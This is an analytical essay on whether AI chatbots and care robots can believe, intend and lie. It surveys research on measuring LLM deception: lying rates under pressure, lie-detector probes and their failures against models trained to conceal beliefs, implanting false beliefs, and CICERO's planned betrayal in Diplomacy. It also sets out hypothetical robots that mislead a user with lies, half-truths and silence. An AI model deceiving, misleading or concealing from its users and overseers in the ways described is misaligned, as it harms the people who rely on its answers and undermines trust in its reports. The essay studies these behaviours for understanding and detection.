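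Williams and Bayne themselves think chatbots are proto-asserters, comparable to a toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "Zoo!" The toddler has only some of the abilities that assertion requires, and those only in part. Beliefs may come in degrees in the same way. A half-formed belief in this sense is different from a credence of 50 per cent, which is a level of confidence. As evidence, Williams and Bayne cite experiments by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark on two of Meta's Llama models. Marks and Tegmark found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When they altered these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. This is better evidence of something like belief than a correlation would be, because it shows that the patterns affect what the model says.

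If beliefs come in degrees, researchers can ask how closely a model's states resemble beliefs, and on which subjects, without first deciding whether models believe anything.

### Telling what a model believes from what it says

The most direct way to find out what a model believes is to ask it when it has no reason to lie. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,500 test cases, each with a factual claim and a prompt that pressures the model to misstate it, for example by asking for a misleading press statement. They also asked about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no claims they added two indirect questions. When the neutral answers agreed, the researchers took them as the model's belief and counted a lie if the answer under pressure contradicted it. When the neutral answers conflicted, they recorded that the model had no belief.

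The lying rates among ten leading models, all since superseded, ranged from 27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), which supports the distinction between truthfulness and honesty.

Ren and colleagues used another language model to classify the answers, and its classifications matched human labels in 86 per cent of the 150 cases they checked. They later removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied. Its replies matched their classification 84 per cent of the time.

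A larger doubt is whether the model intends to deceive. Ren and colleagues include that intention in their definition of lying, but they build it into their scenarios instead of testing for it. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), one of the six kinds of prompt is a request to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. A model that does so may not be lying, because it may only be writing words for someone else to deliver, as a speechwriter does.

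A neutral answer in one conversation also may not reveal what the model believes in another. Smolin and Wilder had two models each reason about the same case several times, and then asked repeatedly for a probability. About half the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning the model had followed. So when a model contradicts its neutral answer, it may have changed its mind. The repeated questions in MASK reduce this problem, but they come from outside the conversation containing the supposed lie.

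In their main experiment, Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single credence could explain many of a model's responses. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, every model gave three probability estimates and made thirteen decisions, some of them bets. The researchers used some of these responses to infer a credence, a number between 0 and 1, and then used it to predict the others. For capable models, the predictions put pairs of responses in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For the best models, asking for a probability gave more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other responses combined.

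The weaker models were less coherent. They often needed a higher credence to take an action when the researchers presented it as a bet, even though the payoffs were equivalent. The strongest model hardly showed this effect. These results are good evidence that capable models have credences in the sense that matters for action, at least in one-off decisions with two possible answers. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that the models believe anything, but the sceptic would then have to explain what else belief requires.

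Such beliefs may not survive an argument. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk sixteen models out of five basic facts, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid is the capital of Spain, using social pressure and general scepticism but no counterevidence. In some conversations, models including Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner accepted that Barcelona was the capital after being told that friends must trust each other. Models released by February 2026 held out longer than their predecessors but still gave way in some conversations. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models did not treat these facts as core beliefs, the kind people protect even when they cannot answer an argument against them.

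Ren and colleagues would count a similar reversal as a lie. A model that says the Earth is flat to please its user may have come to believe it, or may still disbelieve it. The words alone do not show which, but a neutral question in the same conversation, once the pressure has gone, would help to distinguish the two.

How a model acquired a belief also seems to matter. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted facts in models by several methods and tested whether each model applied them widely, kept them when challenged and represented them internally as it did other facts. Facts placed in the prompt often failed these tests, while facts learned from further training on invented documents did well. So if a robot's language model learns where the medicine is from one line in its prompt, Hana may find it easy to talk the robot out of that belief.

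Other researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether a statement is true or honest. The probe may instead learn to detect something that merely accompanies honesty in its training examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) checked eight earlier probes for this problem. In one test, the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is correct but breaks the formatting rule, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it. On tests like this with a Llama model, all but one of the earlier probes did worse than chance, because they tended to rate the wrong answer in the required format as the honest one. The exception gave reversed results on other tests.

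Von Klinski and colleagues also had models play characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Most earlier probes could separate the characters' false answers from the ordinary assistant's true ones, but only the false answers followed an instruction to play a character, so the probes could detect that instead. When both answers followed the same instruction, one probe's score fell from 0.90 to 0.33, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers' new probe scored 0.98 on both versions, though they had trained it to avoid the confusions they tested for. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. This counts a model as lying even when it is acting the part of a flat-earther, so a perfect score would show only that the probe can detect answers the ordinary assistant would deny.

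Probes also transfer poorly to new kinds of material. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes performed much worse once a task required a few more steps of reasoning. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes a benchmark of 72,863 lies and honest answers. On its questions about hazardous knowledge, only a probe trained on the benchmark detected the lies. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent internal signs of truth only in more capable models, and did not determine whether the models use these signs to choose their answers. Marks and Tegmark's experiments suggest that some models do.

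The hardest test for a lie detector is a model that has learned to hide something. Cooney and colleagues tried four detectors on the models they had trained to conceal a belief, such as the one that denied knowing its user's gender. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. The three detectors that relied on internal activity or word probabilities scored between 0.50, which is chance, and 0.65, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on models that had merely been told to lie. The fourth, a language model that read the other model's written reasoning, scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in that reasoning.

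Researchers can test lie detectors only on lies they can recognise in some other way, because they must already know what a model believes before they can label its answer a lie. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about a model's beliefs, although they may still help auditors who combine them with other evidence.

Unlike a chatbot, a robot provides evidence of its beliefs through its movements. Engineers can move medicine from a drawer to a room upstairs while the robot watches, ask where it is, and later tell the robot to fetch a dose. If the robot says "In the drawer" and then drives upstairs, it may have said something it doesn't believe, or its language model may never have received the location record that its navigation system used.

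## Intending a belief and merely causing one

On the traditional definition, a robot that says something it believes is false has not lied unless it intends its listener to believe the statement. Suppose Hana's medicine is upstairs. She asks three care robots where it is, and each answers, "It is in the drawer."

The first robot is mistaken, because it never recorded that the medicine had moved.

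The second robot knows where the medicine is, but its speech system is restarting and can play only one sentence, left over from yesterday. If the robot doesn't answer a question from Hana within ten seconds, an alarm will summon an ambulance. The robot plays the old sentence to prevent the alarm, and expects Hana to believe it.

The third robot also knows where the medicine is. It wants Hana to look in the drawer so that she stays off the stairs.

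Hana forms the same false belief each time, but on the traditional definition only the third robot lies. The mistaken robot does intend her to believe that the medicine is in the drawer. It isn't lying, because it believes this itself. The alarm robot disbelieves its sentence and foresees the effect on Hana, but that effect is a by-product. (If lying requires no intention to deceive, the alarm robot may be lying too.)

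### Commitments and side effects

An intention is more than a strong desire. The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention*, calls people "planning creatures", who often settle in advance what they will do. On his theory, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), an intention controls conduct, resists reconsideration and gives the agent a starting point for working out how to achieve it. It should also be consistent with the agent's beliefs and other intentions. A robot that merely wants Hana off the stairs can weigh that desire against her need for exercise. Once it intends to keep her off them, it has to find a way to do so, and it shouldn't also plan to send her up for her slippers.

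In 1990 the computer scientists Cohen and Levesque turned this idea into a logic. They defined intention in terms of what they called a persistent goal. An agent with a persistent goal wants something to become true, believes that it isn't true yet, and keeps the goal until it believes either that it has succeeded or that it never will.

The third robot fits this pattern. If Hana looks doubtful, it has a reason to add, "I saw it there myself." The alarm robot has no such reason, because the alarm has already stopped. The definition fits less well if Hana already thinks the medicine is in the drawer and only wants confirmation. The robot can't have a persistent goal of making her believe something it thinks she already believes, so its goal would have to be to keep her believing it.

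*Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) calls Cohen and Levesque's approach much cited but rather complicated, and reports that later logics of this kind took intention as basic instead of defining it. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, for example, gives intentions equal status with beliefs and desires. An engineer could build a robot this way, with a list of current intentions alongside its belief base. As with beliefs, calling the entries intentions would mean little unless they affected what the robot did.

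Cohen and Levesque also held that agents need not intend every side effect they expect. *Hyperintensional Intention* (Khaitovich and Özgün, 2025) repeats the example of a patient who has a tooth filled and may know that it will hurt without intending to be in pain. Bratman's best-known case, which Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* traces to earlier discussions of wartime bombing, compares two pilots. One bombs a school to terrorise the enemy population, while the other bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will also destroy the school next door. Both expect children to die, but only the first pilot needs their deaths for his plan to work. Similarly, only the third robot needs Hana to hold the belief for its plan to work.

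A legal text, *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, uses failure as the test for distinguishing intended effects from foreseen side effects. An action has at least partly failed if an intended effect does not occur, but whether a foreseen side effect occurs makes no difference to its success. If Hana ignores the answer, the alarm robot has still done what it set out to do, but the third robot has not.

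Not intending a result does not always excuse causing it. Suppose a man is paid to pump water into a house and keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, even though he neither intends nor wants to harm them. By the same reasoning, the alarm robot misleads Hana intentionally without intending to mislead her. A definition of deception that requires a robot to act "intentionally" may therefore cover more cases than one that requires an intention to mislead.

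The third robot does not have to intend that Hana's belief be false. Its plan would work just as well if the medicine were in the drawer. As Khaitovich and Özgün point out, people can rationally intend something without intending everything they know follows from it. The robot intends Hana to believe that the medicine is in the drawer, and it believes that the medicine is somewhere else, which is enough for a lie. An engineer who searched the robot's plans only for the aim "give Hana a false belief" could easily miss the lie.

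### If the outcome were certain anyway

Many machines have no list of intentions that we can search. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test for such machines in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Under this test, an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make a different action just as good for the agent. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them.

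Suppose the third robot earns 3 points if Hana stays off the stairs and 1 point for a correct answer. If it lies, she stays downstairs and it earns 3, but if it tells the truth, she climbs the stairs and it earns 1. Now suppose Hana will believe the medicine is in the drawer whatever the robot says. Lying still earns 3, but telling the truth earns 4. Since the robot would then do better to tell the truth, producing her belief was its reason for lying. The alarm robot would not switch to silence, because silence would bring the ambulance whatever Hana believed.

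Let U(a) be the expected utility of the chosen action a, and let U(b | o) be the expected utility of an alternative b with outcome o fixed as it would be under a. The agent intends o if U(a) ≤ U(b | o) for some available b. In the example, U(a) = 3 and U(b | o) = 4, so the agent intends o.

Sometimes only a combination of outcomes satisfies the inequality. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax, and she would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. She also receives the charity's newsletter. Ward and colleagues therefore count a set of outcomes as intended only if no smaller set would satisfy the inequality. This excludes the newsletter, because the other three outcomes are enough.

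The test correctly classifies side effects as unintended in the usual cases. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would still light the fire if her car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if the insurer were certain to pay him anyway, so he intends the payout and not the damage to her car. The test also counts means as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were already there. This matters for lying because a liar seldom wants the listener to believe something for its own sake. The third robot wants Hana to believe its answer only because the belief will keep her downstairs.

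What an agent intends also depends on how it sees the situation. Suppose Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend to kill the man he hit. Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend only outcomes it believes it can influence. If Hana happens to fall asleep in her chair, the robot has not intentionally kept her off the stairs, even if this suits its goal.

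These results concern what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent also covers side effects that are almost certain, such as the passengers' deaths when someone blows up a plane for the insurance. A court using this broader notion might judge the alarm robot, or its makers, as harshly as the third robot.

One of Khaitovich and Özgün's examples shows a limit of the test. A patient agrees to a treatment that gives him a 50 per cent chance of keeping his teeth. He intends to have that chance, but does not intend to have a 50 per cent chance of losing them, although he knows that the two are equivalent. The test cannot separate them, because guaranteeing one guarantees the other. This is a defect in an account of human intention, but it may be an advantage in catching lies. If Hana would stop worrying only if she believed that the medicine was in the drawer, a robot could not deny intending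 that belief by describing its aim as "Hana stops worrying".

### The war game

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) combines a similar account of intention with an account of belief to define deception, and illustrates the definition with a war game. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses the same game to illustrate definitions it restates from a companion paper, *Honesty Is the Best Policy*.

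A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. It knows which it is, but its opponent does not. The signaller either defends or retreats, and the opponent sees this and decides whether to attack. The signaller earns 2 points if it is not attacked. It also earns 1 point if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. The opponent earns 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one.

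In one equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its policy alone, the signaller always defends and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat. The table gives the signaller's points against this opponent and against an imaginary one that never attacks.

| Signaller | Action | Points if the opponent attacks only after a retreat | Points if the opponent never attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
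| Strong | Defends | 3 | 3 |
| Strong | Retreats | 0 | 2 |
| Weak | Defends | 2 | 2 |
| Weak | Retreats | 1 | 3 |

Against the real opponent, a weak signaller does better by defending. Always defending earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 points on average, while the honest policy of retreating when weak earns 2.8. The opponent has no reason to change either. Since every signaller defends, sparing them earns the opponent 0.9 points on average, and attacking would earn 0.1.

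Ward and colleagues say that a signaller deceives its target about a claim if three conditions hold:

1. The signaller intends to bring about the target's decision.
2. The target believes the claim, and the claim is false.
3. The signaller does not believe the claim.

The claim in this game is that the signaller is strong. The last column shows why the first condition holds. If the opponent never attacked, the honest policy would earn 3 points on average, and always defending would earn only 2.9. The signaller would then switch to the honest policy, so it always defends in order to prevent an attack.

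For the second condition, Ward and colleagues define belief by behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it knew the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had known the claim was false. The opponent holds back, as it would if it knew the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked if it had known the signaller was weak. It therefore believes that the signaller is strong, and this belief is false one time in ten.

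The third condition holds because the signaller defends whether it is strong or weak. Its action doesn't depend on its strength, so by the behavioural definition it believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak, even though it has seen that it is weak. The traditional definition of lying is stricter because it requires the liar to believe that the statement is false.

The conditions exclude honest accidents. If a submarine correctly reports the position of a minefield but noise garbles the message, it has misled the other vessel without intending to. A tennis umpire who wrongly believes a ball was in, and calls it in, intends the player to believe something that is in fact false, but he does not deceive her because he believes it too. Hana's mistaken robot is in the same position as the umpire.

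The game is an odd model of lying, both because nobody speaks and because the weak signaller stops its opponent from learning the truth rather than giving it a new false belief. The opponent's policy makes sense only if it expects weak signallers to defend too, so when it sees a signaller defend, its credence that the signaller is strong stays at 0.9.

The first condition also concerns the target's decision, not the target's belief. Suppose Hana has wrongly concluded on her own that the medicine is in the drawer. The robot knows she is wrong, and asks her to stay in her chair because, it truthfully tells her, the stairs are wet. She stays, although she would have gone up if she had known where the medicine was. All three conditions hold as worded, yet the robot did not cause her mistake. Ward and colleagues do explain the second condition to mean that something caused the target's false belief,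 so the gap may lie only in the wording. A definition of lying would still have to include that belief among the things the speaker intends.

### Looking for intentions in trained systems

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues applied their test to a program that had learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. In training, the coin had always been at the far right of the level. When other researchers put a coin directly in front of the program, it kept running to the right. So getting the coin was not enough of a reason for its behaviour, though its designers had meant it to be. Programs trained with coins in many places changed course.

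They also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. GPT-4 had therefore intended to make the user seek help, by the test's standard.

In another trial, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, it simply agreed, but if the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting. When its instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it hinted at monkeys until the user said "monkey", then went back to hinting at bananas.

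The last trial was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with explosives until the user named one, much as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or the new sentence may have shifted its priorities from being helpful to being harmless. In both explanations, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make explosives. This could happen with almost any prompt, so a changed answer is only weak evidence of intention unless researchers also try other wordings.

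None of these trials involved a lie. To adapt the method to lying, researchers could tell a model that its reader already believes a false claim and see whether the model still makes the claim.

Later researchers have mostly measured something other than intention. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) gives models a network with a missing link and asks a hard question about whether a path exists, then an easier question that depends on the same link. It treats the answer to the easier question as a sign of what the model believes. If a model tends to affirm broken paths, the paper infers a deceptive intention to fabricate, and if it tends to deny paths that exist, an intention to conceal. But a model that says "yes" whenever it loses track would also tend to affirm broken paths. To find an intention, researchers would also need to know what the model gains from the false answer, or whether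 it would still give that answer if the listener already believed it.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, measures intention by degree, according to how close an agent's behaviour comes to the best way of reaching an outcome. This is more realistic than assuming perfect choices, because an agent may pursue an intended outcome imperfectly if its training ended early, it has other goals or its picture of the world is wrong. But closeness alone does not show that an outcome was intended rather than a side effect. The alarm robot's clear and prompt answer may be almost the best way of misleading Hana even if misleading her is only a side effect.

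Another approach is to ask the model. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), researchers showed models pairs of their own answers to the same item without saying who had written them. An automatic monitor had flagged one answer in each pair as deceptive. The models mostly predicted that they would not give the flagged answer. One model put the probability of giving it at 0.08 or less in every comparison, while another was close to chance on a set of disinformation tasks. The flagged and unflagged answers came from different prompts, so the models may only have predicted how they usually answer. Still, a robot that relied on such predictions to avoid deceiving people would miss many answers an observer would flag.

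### An observer's test and the robot's own knowledge

The definitions in the war game refer only to behaviour. This lets researchers avoid disputes about machine minds, but it makes intentions very common. By these definitions, a thermostat intends to warm the room, because it would switch the heating off if the room were certain to be warm anyway. Even a printed first-aid chart could pass the heart-attack test if it had one box reading "No ambulance yet: call for help" and another reading "Ambulance coming: chew an aspirin".

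The chart's intentions can be attributed to the people who made it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) similarly assesses an AI's intent at the level of design, counting an outcome as intentional if causing that outcome is the reason for an algorithm's structure. This approach works for charts and scripted devices, but not for systems that learn. The designers of the CoinRun program wanted it to collect coins, but it learned to run to the right instead.

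Ward, MacDermott and colleagues also give a second version of their definition, which refers to the agent's own goals and model of the world. They prove that the two versions agree for an ideal agent, which makes the best choice however its surroundings change and switches only when it gains by doing so. If such an agent changes course once an outcome is certain, the new course must be at least as good as the old one given that outcome, as the second version requires. Real robots and language models are not ideal agents, so their behaviour is evidence of their intentions but not proof.

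Suppose a care robot has learned its answers by trial and error. When Hana asks where the medicine is, the false answer "It is in the drawer" earns points because she then stays downstairs. On days when she isn't wearing her hearing aid and is already walking to the drawer, the true answer earns slightly more. The robot contains only a list of situations and the sentences that have earned points in them, so nothing in it represents Hana's belief. Yet an observer who compared the two kinds of day would conclude that the robot intends her to believe the medicine is in the drawer.

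Philosophers could disagree about whether this robot intends anything. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers learners like this one, which do not plan ahead. It cites a legal definition on which someone intends a result if they want it, believe their act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. None of this requires planning. The paper treats it as plausible that a learner desires what earns it reward, but notes that applying the term "belief" to such a learner may stretch the notion. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that people who act intentionally know what they are doing. By her standard, a robot that merely repeats what has earned it reward does not act intentionally, and so does not lie.

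Whichever view is right, the robot cannot knowingly avoid lying. If it has no intention, it has no lies to avoid. If it has one, it cannot recognise its lie, although an observer can. Its makers could retrain it until it stopped saying false things, which would make Hana safer, but the robot would still not be rejecting sentences for being lies.

The makers could instead build the observer's test into the robot. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks the three conditions in every possible situation of a small game. A program that did this for Hana's robot would have to represent what she would believe after each answer, and work out what the robot would say if she were certain to hold that belief anyway. An outside observer can apply the behavioural definitions without looking inside the robot, but a robot that ran the test itself would have to represent the belief it intends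 Hana to hold, even if no line of its code was labelled "intention".

### Deception without intention

Some researchers think intention is the wrong thing to look for. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, without requiring that the system literally have beliefs or goals. They argue that, to reduce risk, it is enough to know whether a machine behaves in ways that people would call deceptive in a human.

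Their main example is CICERO, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and conquest. Meta had tried to make it "largely honest and helpful". In one game, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised to defend England against any invasion there, and then told Germany it was ready to attack. Park and colleagues stress that the plan came before the promise, so CICERO had not simply changed its mind. This looks intentional by almost any standard. To apply Ward's test, we would need to know whether CICERO would still have made the promise if England had been certain to trust it anyway.

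In another game, CICERO went offline for ten minutes and later told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie, but in the philosophers' sense it was one only if the player already knew the excuse was false.

Park and colleagues' definition also covers models that agree with whatever their users say, and models that repeat common misconceptions because they learned to imitate human writing. *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats false or misleading output from language models as "banal" deception. Such definitions help people judge how far to trust a machine, but they are less useful to a robot trying not to lie, because they can group a sincere mistake from training with a deliberate falsehood.

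Language Log's *AI deception?* criticises a 2024 news story about AI lying "on purpose", and the papers behind it, for attributing communicative intentions to chatbots without seriously discussing the philosophical problems. This is unfair to Park and colleagues, who discuss those problems in an appendix. They point out that on functionalist theories, which identify mental states by what they do, a system may have beliefs and goals if these are needed to explain its behaviour. On representationalist theories, it must also have internal representations of the right kind. They think their definition of deception works whichever theory is correct.

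The computer scientists Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey argue that social robots, which are built to keep people company, can deceive people through their appearance and behaviour even if nobody intends it. They are concerned with the false belief and the harm it does. A robot that seems fond of Hana could deceive her in this sense without saying a word, even though its makers only wanted to give it a friendly face.

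*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* describes a continuing dispute about robots that simulate emotion. Some researchers say the simulation leaves users open to manipulation. Others say it deceives no one if the robot shows the emotion consistently and in suitable contexts, and if the design gives people the right expectations. But correct expectations may not be enough. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* describes "partial deception", in which people know they are dealing with a machine but still respond to it emotionally.

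### When people see an intention to deceive

Ordinary people do not seem to share the philosophers' doubts about whether robots can have intentions. Kneer's experiment varied whether the hotel receptionist Ken was a human or a robot, and whether his statement was false or accidentally true. Participants also judged whether Ken intended to deceive the guest, and rated how much blame he deserved from 1 to 7.

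In every version, roughly three quarters of the participants or more said that Ken intended to deceive. When the statement was false, they said this about equally often of the human and the robot. When it was accidentally true, they were significantly more willing to say it of the human. They blamed the robot about as much as the human, and blamed both less when the statement was true.

When the statement was false, about 10 per cent more participants said Ken lied than said he intended to deceive. Some of them may have thought he did not care whether the guest believed him. If so, they were using "lie" more broadly than the traditional definition allows.

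The story stated what Ken thought but not what he intended, so participants had to infer his intention from his belief, his words and the manager's wish not to be disturbed. The results therefore show that people readily infer an intention to deceive when a speaker says something he disbelieves, for robots as well as for humans, but not that this inference is correct for any real robot. Kneer accepts that robots may lack intentions in the sense that demanding philosophical accounts require. He thinks this matters little in practice, because people's everyday psychology governs how they judge and treat robots.

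People do not apply everyday psychology to AI consistently across settings. Kneer reports other research in which people accepted that an AI's painting was art, but would not say that the AI had wanted to make a painting or had made it intentionally. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) found that messages about language models can also change which mental capacities people attribute to them. A company could therefore make Hana more likely to see intentions in her robot by describing it differently, without changing the robot itself.

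This could also affect whom she blames. Kneer cites experiments he ran with Michael Stuart, which suggest that when people blame a robot, they may blame its human users too little.

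## False beliefs caused without a lie

Suppose a robot puts Hana's medicine in the kitchen drawer in the morning and later moves it upstairs. When she asks whether the medicine is in the drawer, the robot can answer, "I put it in the drawer this morning", to keep her from guessing that it has moved the medicine. The linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay published a similar example in 1981. John asks Mary, whom he has just started dating, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary replies that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she also went on a date with him last night.

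Neither answer is a lie on the traditional definition, and a sincerity filter would allow both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Mary's answer a palter, and reports that a few philosophers would call such cases lies. Hana and John still end up with the same false beliefs a lie would have given them.

### How a true answer misleads

People often convey more than they say. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, imagines someone asking how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank. Another person replies that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker hasn't said that the friend is likely to steal, but may well have suggested it. Grice called this kind of suggestion an implicature.

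He explained it by treating conversation as a joint activity, like two people mending a car. Each expects the other to contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires, an expectation Grice called the Cooperative Principle. He divided it into four groups of maxims:

- Quantity: say as much as the conversation requires, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe is false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
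- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Hana can use these expectations to interpret the robot's answer. She asked where the medicine is now, and the robot told her where it put the medicine this morning. If the robot is cooperative, its answer must be relevant to her question. A cooperative robot that knew the medicine had moved would have said so. She concludes that the medicine is still in the drawer. Her reasoning is sensible, but she is wrong to assume that the robot is cooperating. Grice warned that a speaker who quietly breaks a maxim is liable to mislead.

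An implicature depends on the question as well as the answer. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she says, "I have to work." He gathers that she isn't going. If he had asked what she was doing today, he might have inferred nothing about the party from the same answer. Barb is lying if she doesn't have to work, but only misleading him if she does and knows she is going to the party anyway. Similarly, "I put it in the drawer this morning" would be a harmless reply if Hana had asked what the robot did after breakfast. The robot could also cancel the implicature by adding "but I've moved it since."

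Some implicatures come from grammar rather than the conversation. On the encyclopedia's account, someone who says "Ravel, a Spaniard, wrote Spanish-style music", knowing that Ravel was French, misleads without lying, because she implies that he was Spanish but doesn't say it. By the same reasoning, the robot could say "Your medicine, which is in the drawer, is due at noon" without lying, even if it knew the medicine was somewhere else. Many people would probably call that a lie anyway. Engineers could easily make the filter check such clauses, because the false claim is in the words. They could not do the same for "I put it in the drawer this morning", which contains no false claim.

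Unlike an implicature, which relies on the listener's trust, a double bluff relies on distrust, as when someone tells a suspicious Hana "It is upstairs" to send her to the drawer. Pavel, the traveller in the train joke, would be attempting a triple bluff if he were going to Minsk but told Trofim "Pinsk", expecting him to suspect a double bluff and conclude that Pinsk was the truth. This would be a lie on the traditional definition, although philosophers who think that a liar must invite trust would disagree. To predict what a listener will believe, a robot would have to estimate how suspicious the listener is.

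### Silence and half-truths

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan divided deception into eight kinds, based on what happens to the victim's beliefs and whether the deceiver causes this or merely allows it. The table applies each kind to Hana.

| What happens | The robot brings it about | The robot allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Hana gains a false belief. | It says, "I put it in the drawer this morning." | A visitor tells her the medicine is in the drawer, and the robot says nothing. |
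| She keeps a false belief. | It calls her away just before she opens the drawer. | She mentions that the medicine is in the drawer, and the robot doesn't correct her. |
| She loses a true belief. | It distracts her until she forgets that the medicine is upstairs. | It lets the television distract her until she forgets. |
| She fails to gain a true belief. | It hides the nurse's note about the new place. | It never mentions the new place. |

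In Chisholm and Feehan's sense, sustaining a person's false belief means doing something without which the person would have given it up. To avoid this, a robot would have to compare what Hana will believe if it acts with what she would believe if it didn't. *The Many Faces of Deception* (Sakama and Caminada, 2010) turns Chisholm and Feehan's classification into logical definitions, and it also treats deception as a matter of reasoning about causes.

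Some critics reject the last two of the eight kinds because those rows describe keeping someone ignorant rather than deceiving her. Someone with no idea what Estonia's capital is has not made the same mistake as someone who thinks it is Riga. The distinction is fair, but Hana is likely to form a false belief. If she saw the medicine in the drawer this morning and nobody tells her it has moved, she will assume it is still there.

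Chisholm and Feehan also thought that people can deceive by accident. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Many other philosophers say that Steffi has misled Paul but not deceived him, because they reserve "deceive" for what people do intentionally.

Fallis argues in *Lying and omissions* that half-truths and deceptive silences can be as common and as dangerous as outright lies. A robot that wants to withhold something can do so more openly. Grice pointed out that a speaker can opt out of a maxim by making it plain that he won't cooperate, for instance by saying that his lips are sealed. If the robot says "I'd rather not tell you where it is", Hana knows that she hasn't had an answer. She may guess, correctly, that the medicine is somewhere the robot doesn't want her to go.

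Researchers have done little to test whether language models mislead people without saying anything false. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks for deceptive or misleading output. All 50 test whether models say false things, but only nine test whether they leave out relevant facts. Three include some testing for true but misleading statements, though none focuses on them. Researchers testing for omissions must decide what the model should have said, and those testing for misleading truths must judge what a reader would infer. A robot would need to make the same judgments about its own answers.

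### Glances, sighs and hidden cameras

A robot can also mislead people with its body. If Hana asks for her medicine and the robot glances at the drawer, she may look there first. The glance is not a lie, because the robot hasn't stated anything. The robot may even mislead her without trying to communicate. For example, if it goes to the kitchen at noon every day, she may conclude that it keeps the medicine there.

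Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, offers a definition of robotic deception that covers both words and behaviour. A robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates people's normal expectations of such signals, and this serves some hidden purpose. The purpose may belong to the robot or to someone else, such as its manufacturer. Danaher then distinguishes three kinds of deception by what the signal is about:

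- External state deception is about the world outside the robot. A medical robot might give you a false impression of your health to tempt you into unnecessary treatment.
- Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has a capacity or inner state that it lacks, as when a robot without feelings appears to be sad.
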